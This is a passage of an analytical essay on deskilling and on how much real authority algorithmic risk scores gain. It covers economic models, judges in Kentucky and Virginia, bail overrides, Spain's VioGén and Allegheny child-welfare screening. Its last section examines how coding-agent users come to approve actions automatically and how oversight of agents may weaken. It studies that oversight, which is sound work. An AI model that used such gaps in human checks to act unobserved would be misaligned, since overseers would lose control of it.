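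Several economists argue that automating junior work can break this transmission. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which everyone is first a novice and then an expert. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and acquire that expert's level of skill. Suppose two leading experts with a skill of 100 employ five novices each. After a machine takes over some of the routine tasks, each expert needs only three. The other four novices find work with an expert whose skill is 60. All ten still have jobs, and output rises immediately. But the next generation of experts has an average skill of 84 instead of 100, and will pass on less.

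In Ide's model, novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings and cannot borrow, because a lender cannot seize skill if they fail to repay. They can offer only their labour in return, which the machine has made less valuable. The best experts therefore train fewer people than would be best for society.

The effect can also go the other way. If the machine saves enough supervision time for each leading expert to run two projects with three novices each, all ten can learn from the best. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, because employment has been weaker for junior workers in occupations more exposed to AI. But those data do not include the juniors' next jobs, and the reports of graduates moving to smaller firms are anecdotal. To test the theory, researchers would need to record whom juniors work for, as well as how many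 have jobs.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) presents a model that concerns practice more than mentors. In it, juniors become seniors only by working unaided on tasks where the AI's output cannot be trusted. A "pipeline index" compares the amount of such practice with its level before AI, when it produced just enough new seniors to replace those who retired. Suppose a firm has 100 seniors, 5% retire each year, and the index falls from 1 to 0.5. If the firm dismisses nobody, it still has about 80 seniors after ten years and eventually settles at 50. A firm that counts only its seniors would therefore notice the problem late. The model's remedy is to reserve some of the difficult work for juniors to do without AI.

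*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) points out that a slow fall in the number of seniors would not show which theory is right, because any model in which juniors replace seniors predicts it, and that the quality of the juniors a firm trains is a sharper test. The paper also describes an older theory by the economist Luis Garicano, in which people acquire expertise through separate study rather than junior work. In that case, automating routine problems may make it more rewarding to learn how to handle the exceptions. Where expertise comes from probably differs between occupations. It also matters for oversight, since *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that the loss of junior staff limits how much tacit knowledge reaches the next generation of people who verify AI's work.

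### An assumed loss of 8% a year

Some recent models go further and put numbers on the decline. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, assumes that an institution which hands all its decisions to AI loses 8% of its competence a year, plus another 9% if the competence goes unused. With C for competence and D now standing for the share of decisions delegated, the equation is

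C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09 if unused)

The model has no term for learning, so competence falls whenever D is above zero, however much people practise on the decisions they keep. An institution that always delegated a tenth of its decisions would lose half its competence in about 86 years, and eventually nearly all of it.

Sahoo also assumes a level below which recovery is no longer feasible, and finds that institutions reach it after 15 to 20 years. Varying the rate of loss gives a range of 8 to 50 years. A quantity that can only shrink towards zero will eventually cross any level above zero, yet the paper treats it as a sign of robustness that the institution crosses the level in every scenario.

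Sahoo derives the 8% by analogy from studies of outsourcing, privatised prisons, military contractors and people correcting AI decisions, none of which followed an institution as it delegated to AI over several years. Sahoo also compares a loss of 10% to 15% a month from one study with 12% to 15% a year from another and concludes that both suggest 10% to 15% a year, but a loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year. For the 9%, the paper cites an article as evidence that cognitive skills fade by 10% to 20% a month, but that article is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*.

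### A tipping point that follows from the equations

Park and colleagues, whose danger point of 0.85 came up earlier, do include learning. With H for human capability, D for the share delegated and α for the speed of learning, their learning term is

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D)

The factor H + 0.01 means that people with almost no skill learn extremely slowly. The researchers compare this to bacteria that live inside insects and permanently lose the genes for functions the insect provides. In Krakauer's equation, by contrast, people learn fastest when they have the most left to learn.

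This choice determines how permanent the loss is. Suppose someone with no skill starts practising without AI, and the learning rate is 0.05 in both equations. They would reach half of full capability after about 14 time steps under Krakauer's equation and about 92 under the one by Park and colleagues. Park and colleagues put the figure at about 2,000, which does not follow from their equation, and write that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

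In their simulation, human capability falls most steeply when AI capability is 0.85. Every falling curve has a steepest point, so finding one does not prove a tipping point exists. Without the simulation's random variation, the state in which people keep all their skill remains stable until AI capability reaches 1. The model also closely fits school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but for that test the researchers replaced delegation with internet use. They therefore left out the equation for how people come to delegate, which the tipping point depends on.

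Park and colleagues' estimate for compulsory practice needs similar care. They report that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability, but this is a rise from 0.159 to 0.305, still less than a third of full capability. They also call the tipping point a hypothesis.

Researchers could test these models with better data. To check the yearly loss, they could give unaided tests every year in offices that delegate different shares of the same work. Sahoo's equation predicts that an office that steadily delegates half its decisions will lose about 18% of its competence in five years, even if it uses its remaining skills all the time. If such offices kept their competence, the equation would be wrong. If there is a tipping point, unaided scores should drop suddenly after a small improvement in the AI, and offices should have either high scores or very low ones, with a gap between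 the two groups. If scores declined smoothly, there would be no reason to assume a tipping point.

Withdrawing the AI would be another test. The teams with the least skill should improve most slowly at first if Park and colleagues are right, and fastest if Krakauer is right. At the Finnish firm, accountants who could hardly do the task made clear progress within about two years, which is evidence, though from only one firm, against near-permanent loss. But they had experts to learn from, and without test scores nobody can tell how slowly they improved at first.

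## Judges and risk scores: authority that drifted back to people

Unlike the Finnish accountants, who stopped doing the work once software did it for them, judges who receive a risk score still decide every case themselves, so they stay in practice. Studies of these courts offer little evidence about deskilling, because none tested how well judges decide without a score after years of seeing one. They do show how closely judges followed the scores, including over about fifteen years in one state.

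Before trial, a risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence. The judge uses it to decide whether to release the defendant and whether to require bail, a payment that secures the release. At sentencing, the score estimates how likely the defendant is to commit another crime after the conviction. Most of these tools are points systems, not AI in today's sense. Statisticians search old records for facts associated with reoffending, such as youth or earlier convictions, and assign points to each. Courts sort the totals into groups, usually with a recommendation for each.

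The law leaves formal authority with judges, who can almost always ignore the recommendation. It is unclear how much real authority the score gains.

### Kentucky: a large change that faded

A 2011 law in Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when they set bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied how their decisions changed. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reported, and it rose more among those with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

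Anyone who evaluated the law in its first months would have found an effect more than twice as large as the one that remained less than five years later. The early figure also probably overstates how many more people went free, because some of these defendants would otherwise have paid bail and gone home.

Judges might also have become more lenient in 2011 without the law. A gradual trend can't easily explain a jump within months, but a new law can change several things on the same day. The economist Alex Albright found a better comparison, also in Kentucky. Judges there had seen risk scores before June 2011. From then on they also received a recommendation, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off.

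Suppose, with invented figures, that lenient decisions rise from 50% to 65% just below the cut-off and from 40% to 43% just above it. The three-point rise just above the cut-off reflects whatever else changed that month. Subtracting it from the 15-point rise just below the cut-off leaves 12 points as the effect of the recommendation, if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

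Albright found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that better information can't explain this, since the predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, who could point to it if a released defendant committed a crime. The comparison covers only the period up to 2013, so it does not show whether this effect also faded.

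### Virginia: fifteen years of sentencing recommendations

Virginia lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994. To free prison beds, the state aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk score to select them. Courts statewide began using the score in July 2002 for people who faced jail or prison for drug offences, theft or fraud. If someone scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the sentencing form recommended diversion, which meant probation or a similar penalty, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise have gone to prison.

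A judge could ignore the tick without giving a written explanation. Virginia requires one only for sentences outside the recommended range, and the tick added diversion to that range without removing the other options.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were alike in age, offence and criminal record, so any difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation to divert those below it. Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44% of the cases that had one, and they diverted 16% of defendants without one.

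Judges departed from the recommendations most consistently for young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, more than the nine points for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Among defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion. The score still raised their chance of jail or prison by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations.

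Judges also departed from the score in ways that are harder to defend. Among defendants not recommended for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to grant it to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. Racial gaps did not clearly change statewide, but they widened in the half of courts that responded most to the score.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing changes among defendants eligible for a score with changes among those who were not. Eligible defendants were no less likely to go to jail or prison than before, and their sentences were no shorter on average. Judges seem to have been more lenient when the box was ticked and stricter when it was not.

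Reoffending did not clearly fall either. New felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, while some other measures were flat or fell slightly. Earlier simulations had suggested that an algorithm making pretrial decisions could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, but they assumed that the algorithm would replace the judge, and Virginia's judges had aims besides preventing crime. In the 2024 journal version, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strictly following the risk scores would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people.

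### How the influence faded in Virginia

The score's influence was greatest in its first two years, and the gap between defendants on either side of the cut-off had narrowed by the 2004–2005 fiscal years. In most later periods, Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish the gap from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who received diversion also fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

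The gap at the cut-off measures real authority better than the diversion rate, which also depends on how strict judges are in general. In this invented example, judges seem to follow the recommendation almost as often ten years later, although it no longer affects what they do.

| | Diverted just below the cut-off | Diverted just above the cut-off | Effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
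| First year | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Ten years later | 38% | 38% | 0 points |

Virginia's yearly estimates are imprecise, so the risk score may have kept some influence on judges. Stevenson and Doleac offer two explanations for the decline. The score may have been prominent at first because it was new and judges had recently attended training, or judges may have tried it and not found it useful. Sentencing records alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

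Judges may not have regained all the influence that the risk scores lost. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiated the sentence in advance. Courts calculated a score for only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible, partly because they tended to skip it when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence. To learn who decides, a researcher would need to record who proposed each sentence as well as who signed it.

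### Scores as cover for a decision

Judges differ widely in how they regard these tools. In a survey of Virginia judges cited by Stevenson and Doleac, half said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics". *Judging Risk*, which examined the state's sentencing data, also found that use of the score varied greatly.

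Even judges who agree with a score may be using it to defend a decision they wanted to make anyway. Virginia had a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. After courts adopted it, sentences for rape became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac think a low score protected judges from public anger over lenient sentences. They heard this explanation from several judges but did not test it directly.

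Judges can also use scores to justify harsh decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that they cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to support punitive decisions that eased the pressure of heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Measuring agreement only in the weeks before an election would therefore overestimate the algorithm's lasting authority.

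*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research from several fields, concludes that such tools have had at most a modest effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The large effect Albright found is compatible with this because it applies to marginal cases, and a recommendation can change many of those while barely changing the average across all cases.

### The outcome nobody observes

When judges overrule a risk score, they may be correcting its errors or adding their own. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

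Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or commit a new offence. An algorithm would also release 80, but only 70 of them are the same people, including 10 of the 12 who missed court or offended. The judge jailed the other ten people the algorithm would have released, so the court's records can't show how many of them would have missed court or offended. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 10, which is better than the judge's 12, to 20, which is worse.

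Stevenson and Doleac avoided this problem by counting new convictions among everyone sentenced, including people in prison, and comparing the totals with and without the score. This comparison can show whether a policy reduced crime, but not whether a particular judge's departures from the score were wise.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) evaluates the judges' overrides themselves. It covers 37,855 bail cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large city in the eastern United States. Judges there work in shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. The 62 judges therefore saw similar defendants, but their release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%.

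If a judge had released everyone, the researchers could have measured how often defendants get into trouble when none are jailed. No judge did, so they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of trouble among the people that judge released, and extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how much trouble there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

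They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared those releases with the 85% who had the lowest scores, so the method did not penalise judges for being lenient. It did assume that detention was only meant to prevent missed court dates and new crimes. That is the legal rule for bail in this city, but sentencing judges may pursue other aims, so the same test would be unfair to Virginia's judges.

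### Most overrides made decisions worse

The decisions differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. Defendants went free in 54% of the cases where the algorithm recommended detention, and stayed in jail in 12% of those where it recommended release. These figures reflect defendants' money as well as judges' choices. The researchers counted a defendant as detained if the judge set bail that the defendant could not pay, so the same bail decision could count as release for one defendant and detention for another.

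Bail hearings in this city usually last less than five minutes, and judges generally decide beforehand from a written report. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, such hurried work should give more authority to whoever makes the recommendation. But the judges frequently override the recommendations, so a heavy workload does not always have this effect.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate, and 10% did better. On average, judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Under a more cautious method that extrapolated less, at least 87% of judges still did worse. They kept the 90% and 10% estimates in the 2025 journal version.

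They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, but this is much less certain. Extending the line gives an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have got into trouble if released, compared with 15.9% of those who actually were. Since 83% went free, the rate among those detained would have been about 9%, which would mean judges tended to detain the safer people. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points. If the true figure were 16.7%, the rate among detained defendants would be about 21%, and judges would have been right to consider them riskier.

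The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so a court could not use override rates to tell which judges were improving on the recommendations. Experience and political party did not predict who did well either, though former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Angelova and colleagues think the better judges made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, those judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people without detectably reducing trouble among those they released.

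### How long a court would have to watch

These results suggest giving judges different amounts of freedom, depending on whether their overrides help. The differences in judges' performance seem to last. After correction for chance, the correlation between judges' performance in the first and second halves of the period was 0.64.

Identifying which individual judges are better is much harder. Over nearly three and a half years, each judge handled an average of about 610 cases and released about 507 defendants. With a trouble rate near 16%, chance alone gives each judge's rate a margin of error of about 3 points, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm. After one year, the margin would be about 6 points. Halving the 3-point margin would take four times as many cases, or almost 14 years at the same pace.

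Courts can learn sooner whether judges as a group are following the recommendations, because they can pool all the judges' cases and don't have to wait for outcomes. They would have to repeat that measurement every year, since in Virginia the score's influence had begun to fade by its third year. Judging the quality of the overrides takes longer, so a court could combine several years of data or compare groups of judges instead of individuals. It would also have to keep assigning cases at random, because otherwise a judge who received riskier defendants would look less skilled than a colleague who received safer ones.

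## Police and child-welfare screeners: telling agreement from deference

American judges overrule risk scores too often to be approving them automatically, but Spanish police officers reportedly accept theirs about 95% of the time. The officers use VioGén, a system that estimates how likely a woman who has reported violence by a current or former partner is to be attacked again. The risk level determines what protection the police must give her.

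### VioGén and its 95% acceptance rate

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 it had covered more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million assessments, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025). Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, reports 106,992 active cases in November 2026.

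An officer interviews the woman, checks other sources, and answers a few dozen questions, such as whether the attacker used a weapon. A formula weighs the answers and assigns a risk level. Each level has compulsory measures, from follow-up calls at the lowest to round-the-clock protection at the highest. Officers repeat the assessment within 72 hours for extreme risk and within 60 or 90 days for low risk. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues describe the version in use until 2024 as classical statistics with a fixed list of risk factors, so it was not AI in today's sense.

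The 95% figure dates from 2014, according to both AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* and the ministry's manual *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (about 2018), which credits it to a work by Zurita. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure a decade later, for an investigation that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). It is unclear whether anyone had measured it again by then. The ministry has replaced the questionnaire since 2014, so the original figure describes how officers responded to a form they no longer use.

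*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, treats the figure as clear evidence that officers delegate the decision to the system. At one point it describes the figure as 95% of officers, but the figure is a share of assessments. It could result from every officer changing one risk level in twenty, or from one officer in twenty changing all of theirs.

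### Killings after low scores

Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The New York Times found risk scores for 98 women in judicial reports on such killings, and 55 of them had been rated negligible or low, the two lowest levels. More recently, Madrid's regional government said that three of the last four women killed in the region had a low rating. It wants an urgent review of the system because only 1% of active cases are rated at high or extreme risk, according to *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026).

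The scores can still be useful despite these figures. In 2024, 83% of active cases were in the two lowest levels. The higher levels account for 43 of the 98 killings, so if the shares were similar in earlier years, women at those levels were roughly four times as likely to be killed as women at the lowest two. Most killings can still follow low scores because most women have low scores. The ministry also objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others.

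A killing after a low score also does not show that the officer deferred to the score, since the officer may have considered the case carefully and agreed. In January 2022 police accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks later. Her neighbours told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. Missing information like this can mislead both the formula and the officer.

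Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported in December that the ministry was preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of killings and attempted killings. The new factors may improve the scores, but they will not show how officers respond to the scores.

### One rate, two unknowns

An acceptance rate combines how often officers would have chosen the same level themselves with how often they give way when they would not have. Let a be the share of cases in which they agree independently, and d the share of the remaining cases in which they accept the score anyway. Then

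acceptance rate = a + (1 − a)d

In this invented example, three police stations each make 1,000 assessments.

| Station | Agree independently | Disagree but accept | Change the level | Acceptance rate | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0% |
| B | 800 | 150 | 50 | 95% | 75% |
| C | 500 | 450 | 50 | 95% | 90% |

Officers at station A always follow their own judgement, and the system is accurate enough that they rarely need to change anything. Officers at station C defer to the system nine times out of ten. Both stations have the same acceptance rate, and more acceptance data would not distinguish them, because the rate depends on two unknowns, how often officers defer and how often their own judgement agrees with the system. The same problem affects the rates at which judges follow risk scores and physicians in Utah agree with an AI that renews prescriptions.

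Even d is not a pure measure of deference, because officers may give way to the score for reasons other than trust in the software. Raising a woman's level obliges the police to do more for her, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers question the score less as their workload grows. They may be too busy to think about the case, or may disagree with the score but lack the staff to act on their disagreement.

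### Officers can raise the level but not lower it

The 2025 protocol lets officers raise the level if they notice signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover, but they cannot lower it. Martinez and colleagues report the same restriction for the version in use until 2024. However, the manual from about 2018 describes officers choosing whichever level they considered appropriate and giving their reasons, which suggests that they could once lower it too.

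The ministry introduced a new technical platform, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The protocol that followed in mid-2025 abolished the negligible level, so every woman now has at least a low rating. The Ministerio del Interior explains that the old label made it seem that there was no risk, when that risk sometimes led to serious attacks. "Low" now includes women who would previously have been rated negligible, so the share of killings that follow a low rating is not comparable with earlier years.

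There is a good argument for letting police raise the score but not lower it. Underestimating the danger can lead to a woman's death, while overestimating it mainly takes up police time. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) presents the power to raise the score as a safeguard against ambiguous questions and inaccurate answers.

However, the restriction inflates the acceptance rate. Suppose officers think that 50 of 1,000 levels are too low and 100 are too high. If they can change both kinds, they accept 85%. If they can only raise levels, they accept 95%, although they disagree just as often. Anyone comparing acceptance rates over time needs to know which rule applied in each period.

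Officers can also disagree without overriding the score. Under the 2025 protocol, they may fill in the first questionnaire as often as necessary for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the court file. They may add protective measures beyond those the level requires. An officer who thinks a level is wrong could reconsider a doubtful answer or arrange an extra patrol, and neither would appear in the override rate. To count this disagreement, the police would have to keep every version of the questionnaire and record the extra measures.

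### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made a better test possible. Screeners at the county's child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 to help them. Statistical models trained on past cases use county records to estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another report, and the screener sees the highest score for any child in the family. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the system labels the investigation mandatory, and a screener who wants to close the report needs a supervisor's approval.

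For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the families' records, so the screen displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out reports that had no score, those that the law requires the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation.

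Invented figures for the share of reports that screeners investigate show how such a fault can reveal deference.

| | Screen shows a low score | Screen shows a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score is low | 20% | 40% |
| Correct score is high | 50% | 70% |

Within each column, screeners see the same score, so the 30-point gap must come from other information, such as the phone call or the family's records. Within each row, the families have the same correct score and only the displayed score differs, so its effect is the 20-point gap. The two gaps show that screeners used the displayed score but did not simply obey it.

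The real screeners clearly used information other than the scores and labels they were shown. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can identify wrong scores and override them. The data support a slightly weaker claim, because a screener who never looked at the score would also investigate more of the families with worrying records. By relying on those records, the screener could protect a child just as well without noticing that the score was wrong.

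The effect of the displayed score is harder to determine. Before they had the tool, screeners investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the rate for all reports stayed near 45%. The tool therefore seems to have influenced which families they chose to investigate. But among reports that deserved the label, the displayed score made no visible difference, even when the score for removal was more than 12 points too low. Perhaps screeners had learned from the tool which records to look for, or the calls about families with understated scores were especially alarming.

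Screeners were less successful at compensating for scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they did not clearly investigate fewer families when scores were overstated, and they still investigated more than half of the reports wrongly labelled mandatory. A similar study of Maryland courts, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found the opposite pattern. When people had miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

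The results of the investigations suggest that the screeners' choices were sound. In the 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. But the outcome is unknown for the families that screeners turned away, as it is for defendants whom judges jail.

The fault was also not a true experiment, because it did not affect families at random. A false zero changes nothing for a family with no record. The recalculated scores sometimes included later information, such as a change in who was suspected of the abuse, though De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this mattered less than the false zeros. A "correct" score is one the tool calculated as designed, and it may still overstate or understate the danger to a child.

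The result may not apply to other agencies or newer staff, because Allegheny's screeners could look up the correct records in another system and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start after the tool is introduced would do as well. Spanish officers who began assessing partner-violence cases after 2007 have learned to do so with a score, except in the two regions without VioGén.

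### Five ways to measure deference

An agency does not have to wait for a fault. Each of these measures adds something that the acceptance rate lacks.

| Measure | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before the person sees the score | How often they agree independently and how often they give way | They may put little effort into the first answer |
| Withhold the score in randomly chosen cases | How much the score changes decisions | Some cases lose the benefit of the score |
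| Insert seeded errors | How many wrong scores people catch | Dangerous in live cases |
| Measure the time per case | Whether they had time to examine the file | A slow decision may still be careless |
| Split overrides by whether the AI was right | Whether overrides improve decisions | Someone must know the right answer |

Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommended the first measure to the New York Times. With VioGén, officers could choose a risk level after the interview but before the software calculates one. This would give a and d directly, but it would overstate the officers' independence if they had learned over years of use to predict the formula's answer.

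Withholding scores avoids the risk that people give a careless first answer because they know the score is coming. The cases without scores have to be chosen at random. Allegheny's screeners saw no score for 7.5% of reports, but these cannot serve as a comparison group, because the tool had too little information to score them. If withholding the score seems too dangerous, an agency can delay it instead. The officer would see the score at once in a random half of cases, and in the rest would make a provisional decision first, then see the score before anyone acted. Comparing the provisional decisions with the decisions made with the score would show its influence.

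Seeded errors, meaning wrong scores planted on purpose, test supervisory skill most directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to give screeners wrong scores in a field trial, and they warn that people may behave differently when the calls are hypothetical. An agency could instead mix closed files with altered scores into the normal workload, or plant errors in live cases and have a supervisor correct each one before it affects anyone. It would also need enough seeded errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If an office catches 40 of 50, its catch rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

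Time per case is easy to record and can expose the most careless reviews. If a file takes four minutes to read and a reviewer approves the score after one, they have not read it all. A longer time proves little, because the reviewer may have been on the phone. A more informative check is whether reviewers slow down when the file contradicts the score.

The fifth measure shows whether overrides correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose the score is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. An office that corrects 40 wrong scores but changes 10 right ones ends up with 20 errors. If it corrects only 3 and changes 47 right ones, it ends up with 94, nearly twice the 50 it would have had without any overrides.

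It is hard to tell which predictions of violence were wrong. According to the ministry, about 14% of women rated low risk reported another attack, so one attack does not prove a low score was a mistake. If an officer raises the level and the extra protection prevents an attack, the change may look unnecessary afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each score with the correctly calculated one rather than with what happened later. Researchers could also ask experienced officers to rate a sample of old files without seeing the score, the original decision or the outcome. Officers who knew that a woman had died would probably find warning signs they would otherwise have missed.

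### Paperwork and blame

Institutions can change the override rate without changing what anyone thinks of the scores. In the procedure the VioGén manual describes, officers who disagree with a score give their reasons, while those who agree need only confirm it. Suppose officers disagree with 100 of 1,000 scores but accept 50 of those to avoid the paperwork. The acceptance rate is then 95%, though officers agree with only 90% of the scores. An agency that wants written reasons could request them for a random sample of all decisions, so that accepting a score is not always quicker than overriding it.

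Requiring approval does not always stop people from disagreeing. Allegheny's screeners closed about a third of the reports labelled mandatory, although each closure needed a supervisor's consent. The data cannot show how many more they would have closed without that rule.

Liability can raise or lower the acceptance rate. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal history, and her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her. Like judges, officers may follow a score they doubt because it protects them from blame. Susana Pavlou, who co-authored a European Union report on VioGén, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police" of responsibility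 for assessing the situation. Agudo expects people to be blamed instead, because others will treat any failure of the system as a failure to monitor it. Officers who fear that might raise many risk levels as a precaution, and their lower acceptance rate would not mean that they had examined the cases more carefully.

Setting a minimum override rate would not solve the problem, because officers could meet it by changing levels at random.

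## Users of coding agents: approval given up with experience

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands on the user's computer. It may ask for permission before it acts. Users can tell it to stop asking, and the software records when they do. Spanish police officers have no such option with VioGén's requests to confirm its scores.

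How often a coding agent stops to ask for approval depends on the product and its settings, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In its original default mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asked before each action. OpenAI's Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and asks before going outside it. Devin asks the user to approve a plan and, later, the finished changes. Users can also grant permission in advance by telling the agent not to ask again about one kind of command, writing a standing rule, or approving everything automatically.

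Each of these settings lets the agent make some decisions alone, so the logs show users handing over authority step by step, but not how carefully they read a request before approving it.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

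Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

Experienced users may be supervising less, because they no longer check each action before it happens. Anthropic favours the view that they supervise differently. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

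The rise in interruptions supports the second reading less than it seems to, because a user who stops an agent has not necessarily caught a mistake. In 32% of the interruptions Anthropic sampled, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they already had enough help.

Turns may also get longer with experience. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed a novice at the task and about twelve when the user seemed an expert. If turn length differed as much between new and experienced users of Claude Code, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though interruptions per turn nearly doubled. This is only an illustration, because someone can be an expert at a task and new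 to the tool.

In the next example, also invented, 50 of every 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake.

| | New users | Experienced users who watch and step in | Experienced users who check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the user interrupts | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Mistakes stopped by refusing permission | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Mistakes stopped by interrupting | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Mistakes that get through | 20 | 15 | 35 |

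Both groups of experienced users refuse and interrupt equally often, so their logs look the same. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to know which actions were mistakes and how many of those mistakes the users stopped in time. Timing matters because a colleague can still correct a bad line of code the next day, but may not be able to recover deleted data.

### Changes in users, models and tasks

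The average rate of automatic approval can rise even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 later give up the tool, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), the same rise as in Anthropic's figures.

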